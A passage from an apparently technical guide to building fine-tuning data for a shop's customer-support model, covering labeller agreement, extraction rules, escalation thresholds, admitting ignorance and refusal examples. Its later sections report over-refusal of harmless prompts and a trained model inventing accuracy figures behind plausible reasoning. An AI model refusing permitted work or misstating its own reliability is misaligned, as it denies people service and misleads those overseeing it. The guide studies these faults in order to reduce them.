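Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.83, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Clerk A uses "disputed charge" for 20% of messages and clerk B for 14%, so by chance they would both choose it 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8% of the time. Adding the corresponding products for the other three labels gives $p_e$ = 0.31. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 messages, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.86.

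The table is more useful than the summary number because it shows where the clerks disagree. At least one clerk labeled 22 messages "disputed charge", but both chose that label for only 12 of them. Eight of the 17 disagreements are in one cell, where A chose "disputed charge" and B chose "return". When the clerks read these eight messages together, they found that all of them concerned refunds more than 14 days late. Clerk A had learned from the finance team that these count as disputed charges, but Clerk B had never heard of the rule and followed the guideline as written. If adding one sentence to the guideline led B to choose "disputed charge" for all eight, agreement would rise to 91% and kappa to 0.87.

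High agreement between colleagues can hide the same fault. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) cites a set of labels for statements about European summits. The original coders, after several rounds of training, reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Independent coders who had only the published guideline reached about 0.43. The first team had probably learned part of the rule without writing it down. A model that reads the guideline is in the same position as the independent coders, so the desk should give the final version to somebody who attended none of the discussions and measure agreement again on new messages.

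Some disputes can be settled without changing the guideline. Tai and Li propose a procedure for disagreements between a model and the reference labels, which also works for disagreements between two clerks. The reviewer reads five to ten affected texts next to the guideline. If the written rule clearly supports one label, the reviewer corrects only the wrong label. If the rule is vague or contradicts itself, and the same fault recurs in most of the cases, the reviewer rewrites the rule. If no reading of the existing rule can settle the dispute, it needs a policy decision, which for the shop means asking whoever runs finance. The clerks shouldn't settle it by a coin toss, because the model would then be trained on random labels.

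Tai and Li also check every revision on texts they did not use to diagnose the errors. In both applications, the revised guidelines reduced the targeted errors, though some revisions helped one model and not another.

### Borderline messages and "none of these"

A clerk who writes demonstrations from memory produces clear cases, which don't show the model where the boundary between categories lies. The disputed messages from the labelling exercise are close to that boundary, so they make good demonstrations. For each one, the desk can add a contrast pair, such as a refund 13 days late next to one 15 days late. The desk also needs a rule for messages with two subjects. If a customer reports a double charge and a late parcel in one message, the shop might decide that money takes precedence, and every demonstration should then follow that order.

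"None of these" is the hardest label to teach, since people tend to define it by what it isn't. Tai and Li tested a prompted model on news reports of political violence in Pakistan, with labels for 11 kinds of event and the fallback label "Other". "Other" had the lowest F1, 0.40. F1 combines precision, the share of texts given a label that fit it, and recall, the share of texts fitting a label that receive it. Government attacks on civilians had the next lowest F1, with precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.46, or 2 × 0.85 × 0.46 / (0.85 + 0.46) = 0.60. The model was usually right when it used that label but missed over half of the cases.

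Tai and Li recommend stating positive conditions for a label where possible. The shop's entry for "none of these" could list job applications, press enquiries, thank-you notes and advertising. The demonstrations should include some of these messages that share vocabulary with the real labels, such as a payment company's sales letter full of the word "charge". If the dataset has no "none of these" messages, the model never trains on choosing that label and will probably file the sales letter under a real one.

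### Label frequencies become expectations

Suppose the model can't tell a group of messages apart, and a share $q$ of them are disputed charges. If it gives that label the probability $p$, its average loss on the group (counting all other labels as one) is

$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is zero where $p = q$, so training moves the model's probability towards the label's frequency in the dataset. For messages with some evidence in them, the frequency combines with that evidence. By Bayes' rule, written with odds (the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite),

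$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before reading} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

If a wording is twice as common in messages about disputed charges as in other messages, its strength is 2. If the desk trained the model on half disputes and half other messages, the odds of a dispute are 1 before reading and 2 after, so the model gives the dispute label a probability of 67%. If only one real message in ten is a dispute, the correct odds after reading are 1/9 × 2, a probability of 18%. Training on the balanced dataset therefore makes the model send many messages that aren't disputes to the disputes queue.

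Frequencies also change after training. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after a service outage. The same wording should then get odds of 4/6 × 2, which is a probability of 57%. When they simulated such changes, the harm was smaller than this example might suggest. Averaged over 2,000 simulated shifts, Jev's stated confidence lost at most one percentage point more reliability than that of a classifier trained on each task. Some of Jev's confidence figures were already off by more than one point before any shift.

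Keeping the natural frequencies can also leave a model weak on rare labels. *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors* (2025) used records of 37 smartphone activities, 16 of which made up over 97% of the data. Its fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 on the common activities but did poorly on the rare ones. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) describes two remedies, either weighting the loss more heavily on rare labels or adding more examples of them. The second also works on hosted services that don't let customers change the loss.

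Balancing the labels in a training set isn't always better. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) raised the share of negative product reviews in a training set from about 20% to 50% and tested the resulting models on other tasks. It concludes that balancing may help with detecting toxic comments, while keeping the natural frequencies can help on sentiment tasks with a similar mix of labels.

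*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes a classifier of customer intents trained on 50,000 messages, with roughly equal numbers per intent, and validated on 20,000 messages at the frequencies of the live service. This is a sensible compromise, and the shop can do the same on a smaller scale. It should collect enough varied examples of each rare label, then compare how often the model and the clerks use each label on a realistic sample. If the model labels 20% of the sample as disputes and the clerks 10%, adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough. In the case above, multiplying the balanced model's odds of 2 by 1/9 gives the right answer without retraining.

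### What goes into a field

An extraction demonstration pairs a message with a record. The record is usually in JSON, a text format of field names and values that programs can read. A schema lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. Most extraction conventions concern what counts as a field's value.

For copied text, the guideline has to define where the span starts and ends. Given "my lovely blue kettle from the sale", one clerk may enter "kettle", another "blue kettle" and a third the whole phrase. A workable rule is to copy the shortest phrase that identifies the product. Demonstrations should also keep the surrounding sentence, because it carries information about the span. *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2024) trained a model to output each name and the words next to it, and including even one neighbouring word notably improved the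 results. After "flew to", the model consistently identified ambiguous names such as Jordan or Amazon correctly.

Dates and amounts need a standard form. "Last Tuesday" can become 2026-03-10 only if the context includes the date of the message, so a demonstration without that date trains the model to guess. "03/04" is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, so the shop must pick one reading or leave the field empty. "Forty-two quid" becomes 42.00 in one field and GBP in another. The scoring rule has to match the standard form. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for complex structured extraction, requires an exact match for identifiers and suggests a tolerance of 0.1% for amounts. That tolerance is fine for a research table but wrong for a payment system, because it would accept £42.04 for a £42.00 refund.

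When a message contains several values for one field, the guideline must distinguish repetition from conflict. If a customer complains of two £42.00 payments for the same order, the clerk should list both, because merging them would erase the double charge. For "Order 58113, sorry, 58131", the clerk should record only the corrected number. If the customer writes £42 and the order record shows £24, the shop might record the customer's figure and leave the comparison to a program. Whichever rule the shop picks, it needs demonstrations in which the two figures differ.

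### Empty fields

Suppose all 1,000 extraction demonstrations mention an amount. The correct token after the field name "amount" is then always a digit and never "null", the JSON value for nothing, so by the argument about $p$ and $q$ above, training pushes the probability of "null" in that position towards zero. When a customer writes only "you charged me twice", the model will probably produce a number, perhaps a price that was common in the training data. It learns to invent amounts, even though no demonstration does so, because the desk left out messages for which the correct value was "null".

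*GLiNER* (2023), a small model that finds the kinds of names a user asks for, provides the most direct test. Its developers varied the share of requested kinds that were absent from the training text. With none absent, the model found more of the real names but also reported more false ones. With 75% absent, it missed too many real names. A share of 50% worked best. GLiNER marks spans instead of writing text, so 50% may not be the right share for the shop, but the direction of the effect should carry over.

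Models tend to fill in missing information even before fine-tuning. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports that small models had recall of 0.93 to 1.00 but precision of only 0.15 to 0.43, which it attributes to invented values for absent information. Two fields had an F1 of zero for every model. The paper attributes this to invention too, but if those fields were always blank, many scoring rules would give even a perfect model zero because there was nothing to find.

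Fine-tuning can reduce a model's tendency to invent information that a passage doesn't contain. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) tested entity extraction from legal documents. On passages without the requested information, fine-tuning improved the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 by 47.78% and the 70-billion version, which invented little to begin with, by 7.78%. Both models are now old. The paper also tested whether low token probabilities could identify wrong extractions. It found no usable threshold, because some correct extractions had very low probabilities and some wrong ones had high probabilities. A confidence filter is therefore a poor substitute for demonstrations that leave missing fields blank.

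The shop should start by leaving each field blank about as often as it is blank in real messages, then adjust so that every field is blank in some examples and filled in others. It can also add contrast pairs, such as a billing complaint with its amount and the same complaint without it, so that the blanks don't all fall in one kind of message.

Everyone who writes examples must also mark a blank the same way. "Null", an empty string, "N/A" and a missing field are different token sequences, and a model trained on a mix of them learns to spread its probability over all four. Scorers also treat blanks differently. ExtractBench treats null and a missing field as separate states, and calls a lost value an omission and an invented one a hallucination. A second benchmark of the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), covers enterprise documents. It treats null and a missing field alike and gives credit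 for a correct blank. Under this rule, if two of a record's five fields should be blank, a model that gets the three real values right but invents the other two scores 3 out of 5. A scorer that checked only the three fields that should have values would give it full marks.

### Valid format and correct content

A program can guarantee much of the output format through constrained decoding. At each step, it checks which tokens could still lead to a record that fits the schema and sets the probability of all others to zero, so the model can't choose them. The same method restricts a classifier to the permitted labels. The shop therefore doesn't need to write hundreds of demonstrations just to teach the model formatting rules such as closing brackets.

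A model can produce readable JSON that contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models. Each produced readable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a test with three models and 115 items, asking the provider to enforce the schema changed the accuracy of values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4's share of readable output fell from 87% to 81% with enforcement, so a vendor's enforcement setting needs checking too.

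*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found much the same for tool calls, the structured requests a model writes for other software to carry out. When a model's format was already valid, enforcing the schema did not improve accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, which often got the format wrong, enforcing it raised validity by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5.

A badly designed schema can force a model to invent a value. Suppose the model gives "null" a probability of 0.7 for the amount and spreads the other 0.3 over digits. If the schema requires a number, the decoder removes "null" and the model writes a digit. When the value of a required field is missing, the instructions for *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting records from images, call for a placeholder of hash signs in text fields and the first option in fields with a fixed list of options. The hash signs are easy to spot, but a first option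 such as "credit card" looks the same as a real answer. Every field that a customer might leave out should allow null in both the schema and the demonstrations.

### One message, from text to record

On 12 March 2026 the shop receives this message: "I sent the kettle back ages ago and still no refund! Forty-two quid. You promised it by 20 Feb. Order 58113, sorry, 58131. Is the green one back in stock?" The context holds the message's date and the order record, which shows a payment of £42.00, a return that arrived on 10 February and no refund. The guideline limits the fields to what the customer claims, so that a program can compare the claims with the shop's data. The label may draw on both the claims and the shop's data.

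| Field | Value | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| order_number | 58131 | A correction replaces the earlier number |
| item | kettle | Shortest phrase that identifies the product |
| amount | 42.00 | Digits with two decimals |
| currency | GBP | "Quid" means pounds |
| refund_due | 2026-02-20 | Year taken from the date of the message |
| return_date | null | "Ages ago" is not a date |
| label | disputed charge | Refund more than 14 days late |

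The refund is 20 days late, so the 14-day convention applies. The question about the green kettle doesn't change the label, because money takes precedence. The label comes last so that the model can base it on the due date it has just written.

Two variants make the demonstration more useful. If the same message arrives on 28 February, the refund is only 8 days late and the label becomes "return", but every field stays the same. If the customer leaves out "Forty-two quid", the amount and currency become null, even though the order record shows £42.00 and the model could easily copy it.

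## Writing examples of escalation and of admitting ignorance

The kettle message ended up with the label "disputed charge", and the shop's rule sends disputed charges to a member of staff. Such a rule is one of three grounds for not acting. The model may also lack a piece of information, or it may have everything it needs and still be likely to get the case wrong. (Declining because a request would do harm is different, since a member of staff shouldn't fulfil it either.)

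If the demonstrations answer a disputed charge, a missing order number and a doubtful case with the same "I'll pass this to a colleague", they don't show the model how these cases differ. A disputed charge needs a person even if the model is certain of the answer. A missing order number needs only one short question, which a member of staff would otherwise have to ask. A doubtful case needs a person only if the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of a review.

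| Ground | What the context must show | Demonstrated response | Similar case the model should handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule requires a person | The rule and the fact that triggers it | Hand over | A customer asks what a £4 charge was for, and the record shows a delivery fee |
| Information is missing | A gap that affects the outcome | Ask whoever can fill it | The same request with the missing fact on record |
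| The model is probably wrong | A measured accuracy for this kind of case | Hand over with a draft answer | The same request with a higher accuracy |

### What a handover contains

A handover has two readers, so the demonstrated response contains a note for the member of staff and a message for the customer. For the kettle, the note might read:

> I am handing over order 58131, a £42.00 kettle, because the refund is more than 14 days late. The record shows that the return arrived on 10 February and that the shop has not refunded it. The customer says the shop promised the money by 20 February, but the record does not mention a promise. Please decide on the refund and reply by 13 March.

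The message to the customer acknowledges that the refund is late, says that a colleague now has the order details, and gives the date of the reply. If the context lists stock levels, the message also answers the question about the green kettle, because the rule covers only the dispute.

Every fact in both texts should come from the context. The reply date is justified only if the system message says that staff answer within one working day. If clerks add reassuring deadlines from memory, the model learns to invent them. The note also separates the customer's claim from the record, because staff might take "refund promised by 20 February" as fact. When the reason for escalating is doubt about the answer, the note should include the draft answer and explain the doubt, so that the reviewer has something to check.

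*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies handovers in which a weaker model passes the original query and a condensed version of its context to a stronger one. The shop should likewise attach the customer's own message, since any summary can leave out an important detail. The demonstration must also include the action that creates the handover, such as a tool call, before the sentence that announces it. A demonstration without that action trains the model to announce handovers that never happen.

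The shop can use code to enforce a rule that has no exceptions. For example, a program can open a handover whenever the model outputs "disputed charge". *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer-service system in which a language model chooses between answering, asking and handing over, while ordinary code enforces the handover rules. In a review after launch, 89.52% of the sampled cases passed, compared with 79.00% for the previous system. That comparison covers the whole workflow, so it doesn't show how well the handovers work. The shop would still need demonstrations, because the program depends on the model for the label and the note.

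### Clarifying questions

When information is missing, the right response depends on who has it. The model can look up a delivery date in the order system, but only the customer knows which of two orders to cancel, and only a manager may know whether the shop will accept a late return.

In a good demonstration, the question specifies the missing fact and lists the choices already on record, as in "Which order should I cancel, the kettle or the toaster?" A response such as "Could you give me more details?" makes the customer guess which details are needed. It also fits almost any message, so a model trained on it can reach a low loss without learning to identify what is missing.

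The demonstration should also continue past the question. In one version, the customer picks the toaster and the model cancels that order. In another, the customer doesn't recognise either order, and the model hands the case over with a note containing its question and the customer's reply. These continuations train the model to use the answer and to stop asking. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, a counter outside the model also limits repeated questions.

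A question wastes the customer's time if the answer wouldn't change the outcome. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general test by defining the value of help as the probability that it would make the output materially better. Help can be a customer's answer, a database query or a colleague's advice.

Kiyani and colleagues tried this on four tasks, from medical diagnosis to mathematics, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the model decided for itself, it asked for help far more often than it did under a separate method that learned to estimate the value of help. The learned method missed useful help about as often or less often. Demonstrations of clarifying questions therefore need to be mixed with many examples of incomplete requests that the model can answer anyway, such as "Where is my order?" from a customer with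 two orders.

### The cost threshold

For doubtful cases, the desk can calculate when a review is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is right, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong action and $c_\ell$ the cost of escalating. Acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, and escalating always costs $c_\ell$. The model should act if

$$(1-p)\,c_w \le c_\ell, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

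Suppose a review costs \$5 and an error costs \$40. The threshold is 1 − 5/40 = 0.875. If the model has a 0.80 chance of being right, acting costs 0.20 × \$40 = \$8 on average, so the \$5 review saves \$3. At 0.95, acting costs \$2 on average, so a review would waste \$3. If an error cost \$200, the threshold would be 0.975 and both cases would go to a person.

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. Shaikh instead supposes that the reviewer is right with probability $q$, which changes the threshold to $q - c_\ell/c_w$ if the model has finished its own work. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time lowers it from 0.875 to 0.775. The case at 0.80 should then stay with the model, because acting costs \$8, while a review costs \$5 plus a 10% chance of a \$40 error, or \$9. Shaikh assumes that $q$ is the same for every case, which is optimistic if the messages that are hard for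 the model are also hard for the staff.

The formula also needs an accurate $p$. A model that overstates its chances by 0.10 treats the case at 0.80 as 0.90 and acts, at an average cost of \$8 instead of \$5. Shaikh derives a bound on such losses and concludes that better calibration (how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies) matters more than a cleverer decision rule.

Escalation to a larger model follows the same logic, and it is worthwhile only if the smaller model can handle a fair share of the work. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), a small model passed 30% of its decisions about customers' intents to a larger one. Together they were right 94.2% of the time, as often as the larger model alone, at 37% of its cost. On a second task, where the small model was right only 59.7% of the time, it passed 94% of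 decisions to the larger model, which saved 3% of the cost and did not improve accuracy.

### What *Act or Escalate?* tested

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how eight language models decide whether to act or escalate, and whether SFT can improve those decisions. Their main tests used records of human decisions on up to four subjects: hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each prompt described a case and usually included a hint with an accuracy figure, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

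DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used these choices to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the stated accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which by the fitted line would escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

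They then scored two models on a case in which an error costs four times as much as an escalation, so the correct threshold is 75%. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, made the right choice 62.0% of the time. The prompt didn't mention the costs, which makes that baseline somewhat unfair, but stating them raised the score only to 63.9%. Letting the model reason at length first, without stating the costs, gave 61.9%. Stating the costs and allowing reasoning together raised the score to 78.8%, although the runs with reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250.

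SFT did much better. Each demonstration showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With the \$5 review and the \$40 error, the ratio is 8. A case at 80% accuracy gives 8 × 0.20 = 1.6, which is above 1, so the model should escalate. Training covered three of the subjects and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model chose correctly in 100% of cases on nearly every test, including film preferences, which it hadn't seen in training. The lowest score was 98.3%, on hotel bookings with the costs given in dollars.

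Every one of those prompts supplied the accuracy figure, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned to estimate when its answers are reliable. On the film cases, it only had to find a percentage in a new kind of text and repeat the same sum. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the hotel and loan cases without that figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still wrote out the calculation correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

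Even 84% overstates the model's ability. At a cost ratio of 2 the threshold is 50%, and at 50 it is 98%, so an invented 80% leads to the same decision as most true figures would. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold of 75% is close to the invented figures, the score was only 48% to 68%. The model had learned to apply a rule, but the study doesn't show that it learned to estimate its own reliability. Its worked reasoning makes the problem harder to notice, because an invented 80% looks the same as a measured one.

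The desk should therefore measure the accuracy itself. Suppose the model labels 200 held-out messages "delivery" and gets 190 right, and labels 100 "return" and gets 80 right. Its accuracy is 0.95 for "delivery" (95% interval roughly 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.80 for "return" (roughly 0.71 to 0.87). If the threshold is 0.875, the first interval is above it and the second is below it, so the model can act on deliveries and should pass returns to a person. A program can make that comparison without any training. SFT is useful if the model has to weigh its measured accuracy in the middle of a longer task, and then that accuracy must be in the context both in training and in use.

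One overall accuracy figure would not be enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. GPT-5-mini's implied average of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual kinds of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

### "I don't know" depends on the model

Suppose a customer asks whether a kettle will work in the United States, and the context doesn't include the answer. "I don't know" is a good demonstration if the model being trained would otherwise get this wrong. If the model would get it right, the demonstration trains it to claim ignorance of something it knows. The desk can't tell which case applies from the example alone, so it has to test the model it will train, and test again when it changes to a new one.

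Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) made this test part of preparing the data in *R-Tuning*. They had the model answer every training question, then added "I am sure" to the examples it had got right and "I am unsure" to the others. After training, three models with 3 to 13 billion weights refused 87% to 99% of questions that rested on false premises or invented concepts. Those figures cover only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The examples marked "unsure" kept their correct answers, so the models still trained on facts they had got wrong.

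Training on such facts can also make a model less accurate on other questions. For *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question 170 times and called the fact unknown if it never gave the right answer. In fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell by about 0.8 points for every 10% of the dataset made up of unknown facts it had learned.

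Gekhman and colleagues then took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". The table compares the two versions at the point where training worked best. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
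|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

The second model gave fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. If every "I don't know" went to an always-correct reviewer for \$5, and every wrong answer cost \$40, 100 questions would cost about \$1,100 with the second model and \$2,280 with the first. With longer training, the first model's accuracy fell to 38.8%, while the second model's stayed at 61.8% and it answered slightly fewer questions.

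### Why unknown facts do harm

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a habit of answering without grounds. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) complicate that explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment on newer models and found that accuracy on known facts left out of training fell by about 15 points. They then taught a model which countries invented places were in, giving some places names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers.

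Training on a million invented facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the facts used realistic names, and by at most 4 points when they used identifiers. If a habit of guessing had caused the drop, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. A product catalogue contains many similar names, so it is probably closer to the condition with realistic names.

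They also reduced the loss in accuracy from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model when its output probabilities drifted from those of a copy saved early in training. The model still learned the new facts. Using LoRA alone gave accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes adding a small number of known facts late in training, which takes less compute.

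Interference explains why a model forgets what it knew, but the habit explanation has better support when it comes to whether a model admits ignorance about things it never knew. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each training response into single claims and had another model write five questions about each claim. The model to be trained answered every question twice. If it couldn't recall a claim consistently, they removed the claim from the response, or replaced the whole response with a refusal if too little was left.

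After this treatment, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights declined to write 252 of 500 requested biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT on the original responses. In the biographies it did write, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. The model became more cautious but also less informative, as the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

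### Ignorance that the context can show

The shop's desk can avoid much of this testing because it keeps its facts in the context. If a customer asks for a dispatch date and the record has none, "The record doesn't show a dispatch date yet" is the right response for any model. A contrast pair adds the date to the record and states that date in the response.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies a similar method to models that answer using retrieved documents. Its training examples include both helpful and unhelpful passages, and the target is an answer or a refusal, depending on whether the model can answer correctly with that context. Unhelpful passages matter for the shop too, because if every demonstration with a policy document gives an answer, the model may learn to answer whenever a document is present, even if the document is about gift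 cards and the question is about repairs.

The instruction to admit ignorance should also stay in the system message. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed that instruction at test time, accuracy on those questions fell to zero. SFT may behave differently from reinforcement learning, but testing the model with and without the instruction takes little effort.

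### When an escalation rate becomes a habit

Suppose clerks escalated 30% of return requests to a manager, mostly on busy days, and nothing in the messages or the context shows which days were busy. As with label frequencies, training moves the model's probability of escalating a return towards 30%. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it escalates about three returns in ten, regardless of which ones need it. If it always picks the most likely token, it escalates no returns, but it would escalate all of them if the clerks had escalated 60%.

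A fixed quota can produce the same kind of arbitrary behaviour. One variant of R-Tuning marks the most uncertain half of the training questions as "unsure", regardless of the model's accuracy. If the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, at least 40 of the 50 questions marked "unsure" are ones it got right.

The share of refusals in the training data doesn't alone determine what the model learns. Becker and colleagues built three training sets, each with the same 302 refusals among 2,079 examples, and varied only which claims they kept in the other responses. When they kept only unknown claims, the trained model refused 4 of 500 biographies. It refused 13 when they kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and 214 when they kept only known claims. A likely reason is that the first two sets also trained the model to answer questions it knew little about, so refusals coincided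 with ignorance only in the last set. The number of claims per response also differed somewhat between the sets, which may explain part of the effect.

For the desk, the examples without escalation therefore matter as much as the escalations. Besides angry parcel complaints, they should include other messages that only seem to need a person, such as a request for a receipt that mentions the customer's bank, or an unusual question that the policy answers clearly. A customer who asks what a colleague has already decided should get the decision from the record, without a second handover. These examples also help keep the model from becoming too cautious in unrelated work. Becker and colleagues' model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, and most of the 30 were creative-writing tasks that required no facts it lacked.

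Old handovers are a good source of these examples. If no rule required the handover and the member of staff sent the draft answer unchanged, the model could have handled the case. Cases the model should have handed over but didn't are harder to find, because nobody checks the ones it handles alone. Kiyani and colleagues deal with this by requesting help on a small random share of the cases that seem not to need it.

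Suppose the model hands over 200 of 1,000 messages to staff, who change the outcome of 60. Staff also review a random 80 of the other 800 and find 2 that they would have changed, which suggests about 20 among the 800. By that estimate, the model missed about 20 of the 80 cases where a person would have helped, or 25%. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only 2 cases. Both should go into the next version of the dataset as escalations.

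## Writing examples of refusal

A model on a support desk should refuse to give out another customer's address. It also has to turn down a request to phone the courier, but only because it can't make calls. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected refusals from public training datasets and built a taxonomy of 16 categories, split between things a model should not do and things it cannot do. Several of the categories apply to a support desk.

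| Group | Category | Request at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Should not | Privacy | Give out another customer's address |
| Should not | Legal compliance | Write a receipt with a false price |
| Should not | Chain of command | Offer a discount that the system message forbids |
| Cannot | Modalities | Phone the courier |
| Cannot | Invalid premise | Give the arrival date of an order the customer cancelled |
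| Cannot | Missing information | Explain how to repair a product the customer hasn't named |

The wording of a refusal demonstration should match the real reason for the refusal. "I'm unable to see that address" is false if the order record is in the context, and a model trained on such sentences learns to misdescribe what information it has. The reason also determines how long a demonstration stays correct. If the shop later lets the model place calls, every example in which the model declines to phone the courier becomes wrong, while the privacy refusals remain correct.

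Some requests belong to both groups. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of asking for a graphic image from a model that can't produce images. At the shop, somebody might ask the model, which can't place calls, to phone another customer at home. The demonstration should give the privacy reason, because it will still apply once the model can place calls.

Public data helps least with chain-of-command refusals, which decline requests that the developer's system message forbids. Von Recum and colleagues could collect few of them because most public datasets contain no system messages. Many of a shop's own rules fall into this category, so its clerks have to write the examples themselves. Each refusal should name the rule that applies instead of appealing to ethics in general. Such appeals were common in the collected refusals, but the taxonomy has no category for them because they overlapped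 so much with the specific reasons.

### Over-refusal and XSTest

Over-refusal is declining a request that the model should have fulfilled. A common test for it is XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023), which includes 250 safe prompts containing words or topics associated with harm. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process contains a violent word but only concerns stopping a program.

Scores on XSTest depend on what the judge counts as a refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), one model complied with 81% of the safe prompts under a lenient rule and 71% under a strict rule, which also counts an answer as a refusal if it withholds the core of what the user wanted. Human raters who applied the strict criteria judged that it complied with 74%. Differences within one study are therefore more trustworthy than differences between studies with different judges.

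As a model learns to refuse harmful requests, it also tends to refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) popularized mixing a small number of refusals into ordinary training data. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated that recipe with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe refusals. The two larger of their three models refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest refused 75%. The refusal rate for prompts that only looked harmful passed 20%, and the two rates rose together during training.

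Lu and colleagues explain this by how one training step affects other requests. If the trainer makes a refusal more probable for a request $x$, the change for another request $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $K$ measures how similarly the model's weights affect its outputs for the two requests. In their measurements, $K$ was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming wording, and it hardly changed during training. They used only 25 prompts of each kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if the relation holds, it also works in the other direction: training the model to answer an alarming but harmless request makes it slightly less likely to refuse its harmful neighbours.

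Their own remedy is to add a training stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. This stage trains on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so XSTest is no longer a fair test of the resulting model.

### How a fixed opening becomes a shortcut

Suppose every refusal in the shop's dataset begins "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and no other response does. To predict the first token, the model only has to distinguish refused messages from other messages. Words that are common in the refused messages, such as "address" or "her", will help. The rest of the opening is always the same, so its loss soon falls close to zero.

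When an example refusal opens with an apology, the reasons that follow don't directly affect whether the model chooses to refuse. The trainer computes the loss on those reasons with the apology already in place, so they teach the model what to write once it has started to refuse. If the response instead begins "Delivery addresses are available only for orders on your own account", even its first words depend on the subject of the request.

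Kim and Kim found that 1,922 of the 2,163 responses in the data from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* have the fixed structure of a refusal followed by an explanation. They took 256 safety examples from this dataset and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite the responses in several ways without changing the requests. Some versions kept only the refusal or only the reasons, and others moved the refusal to the middle or the end. Two more versions differed in whether the reasons named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") or referred to it vaguely ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal").

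Kim and Kim mixed each version with the same 1,024 general instructions, then trained four pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion weights on each mixture with identical settings. The table shows the share of prompts that Llama 3.1 8B complied with. Higher is better for XSTest and OKTest, another set of safe prompts with alarming words, and lower is better for AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which are sets of harmful prompts.

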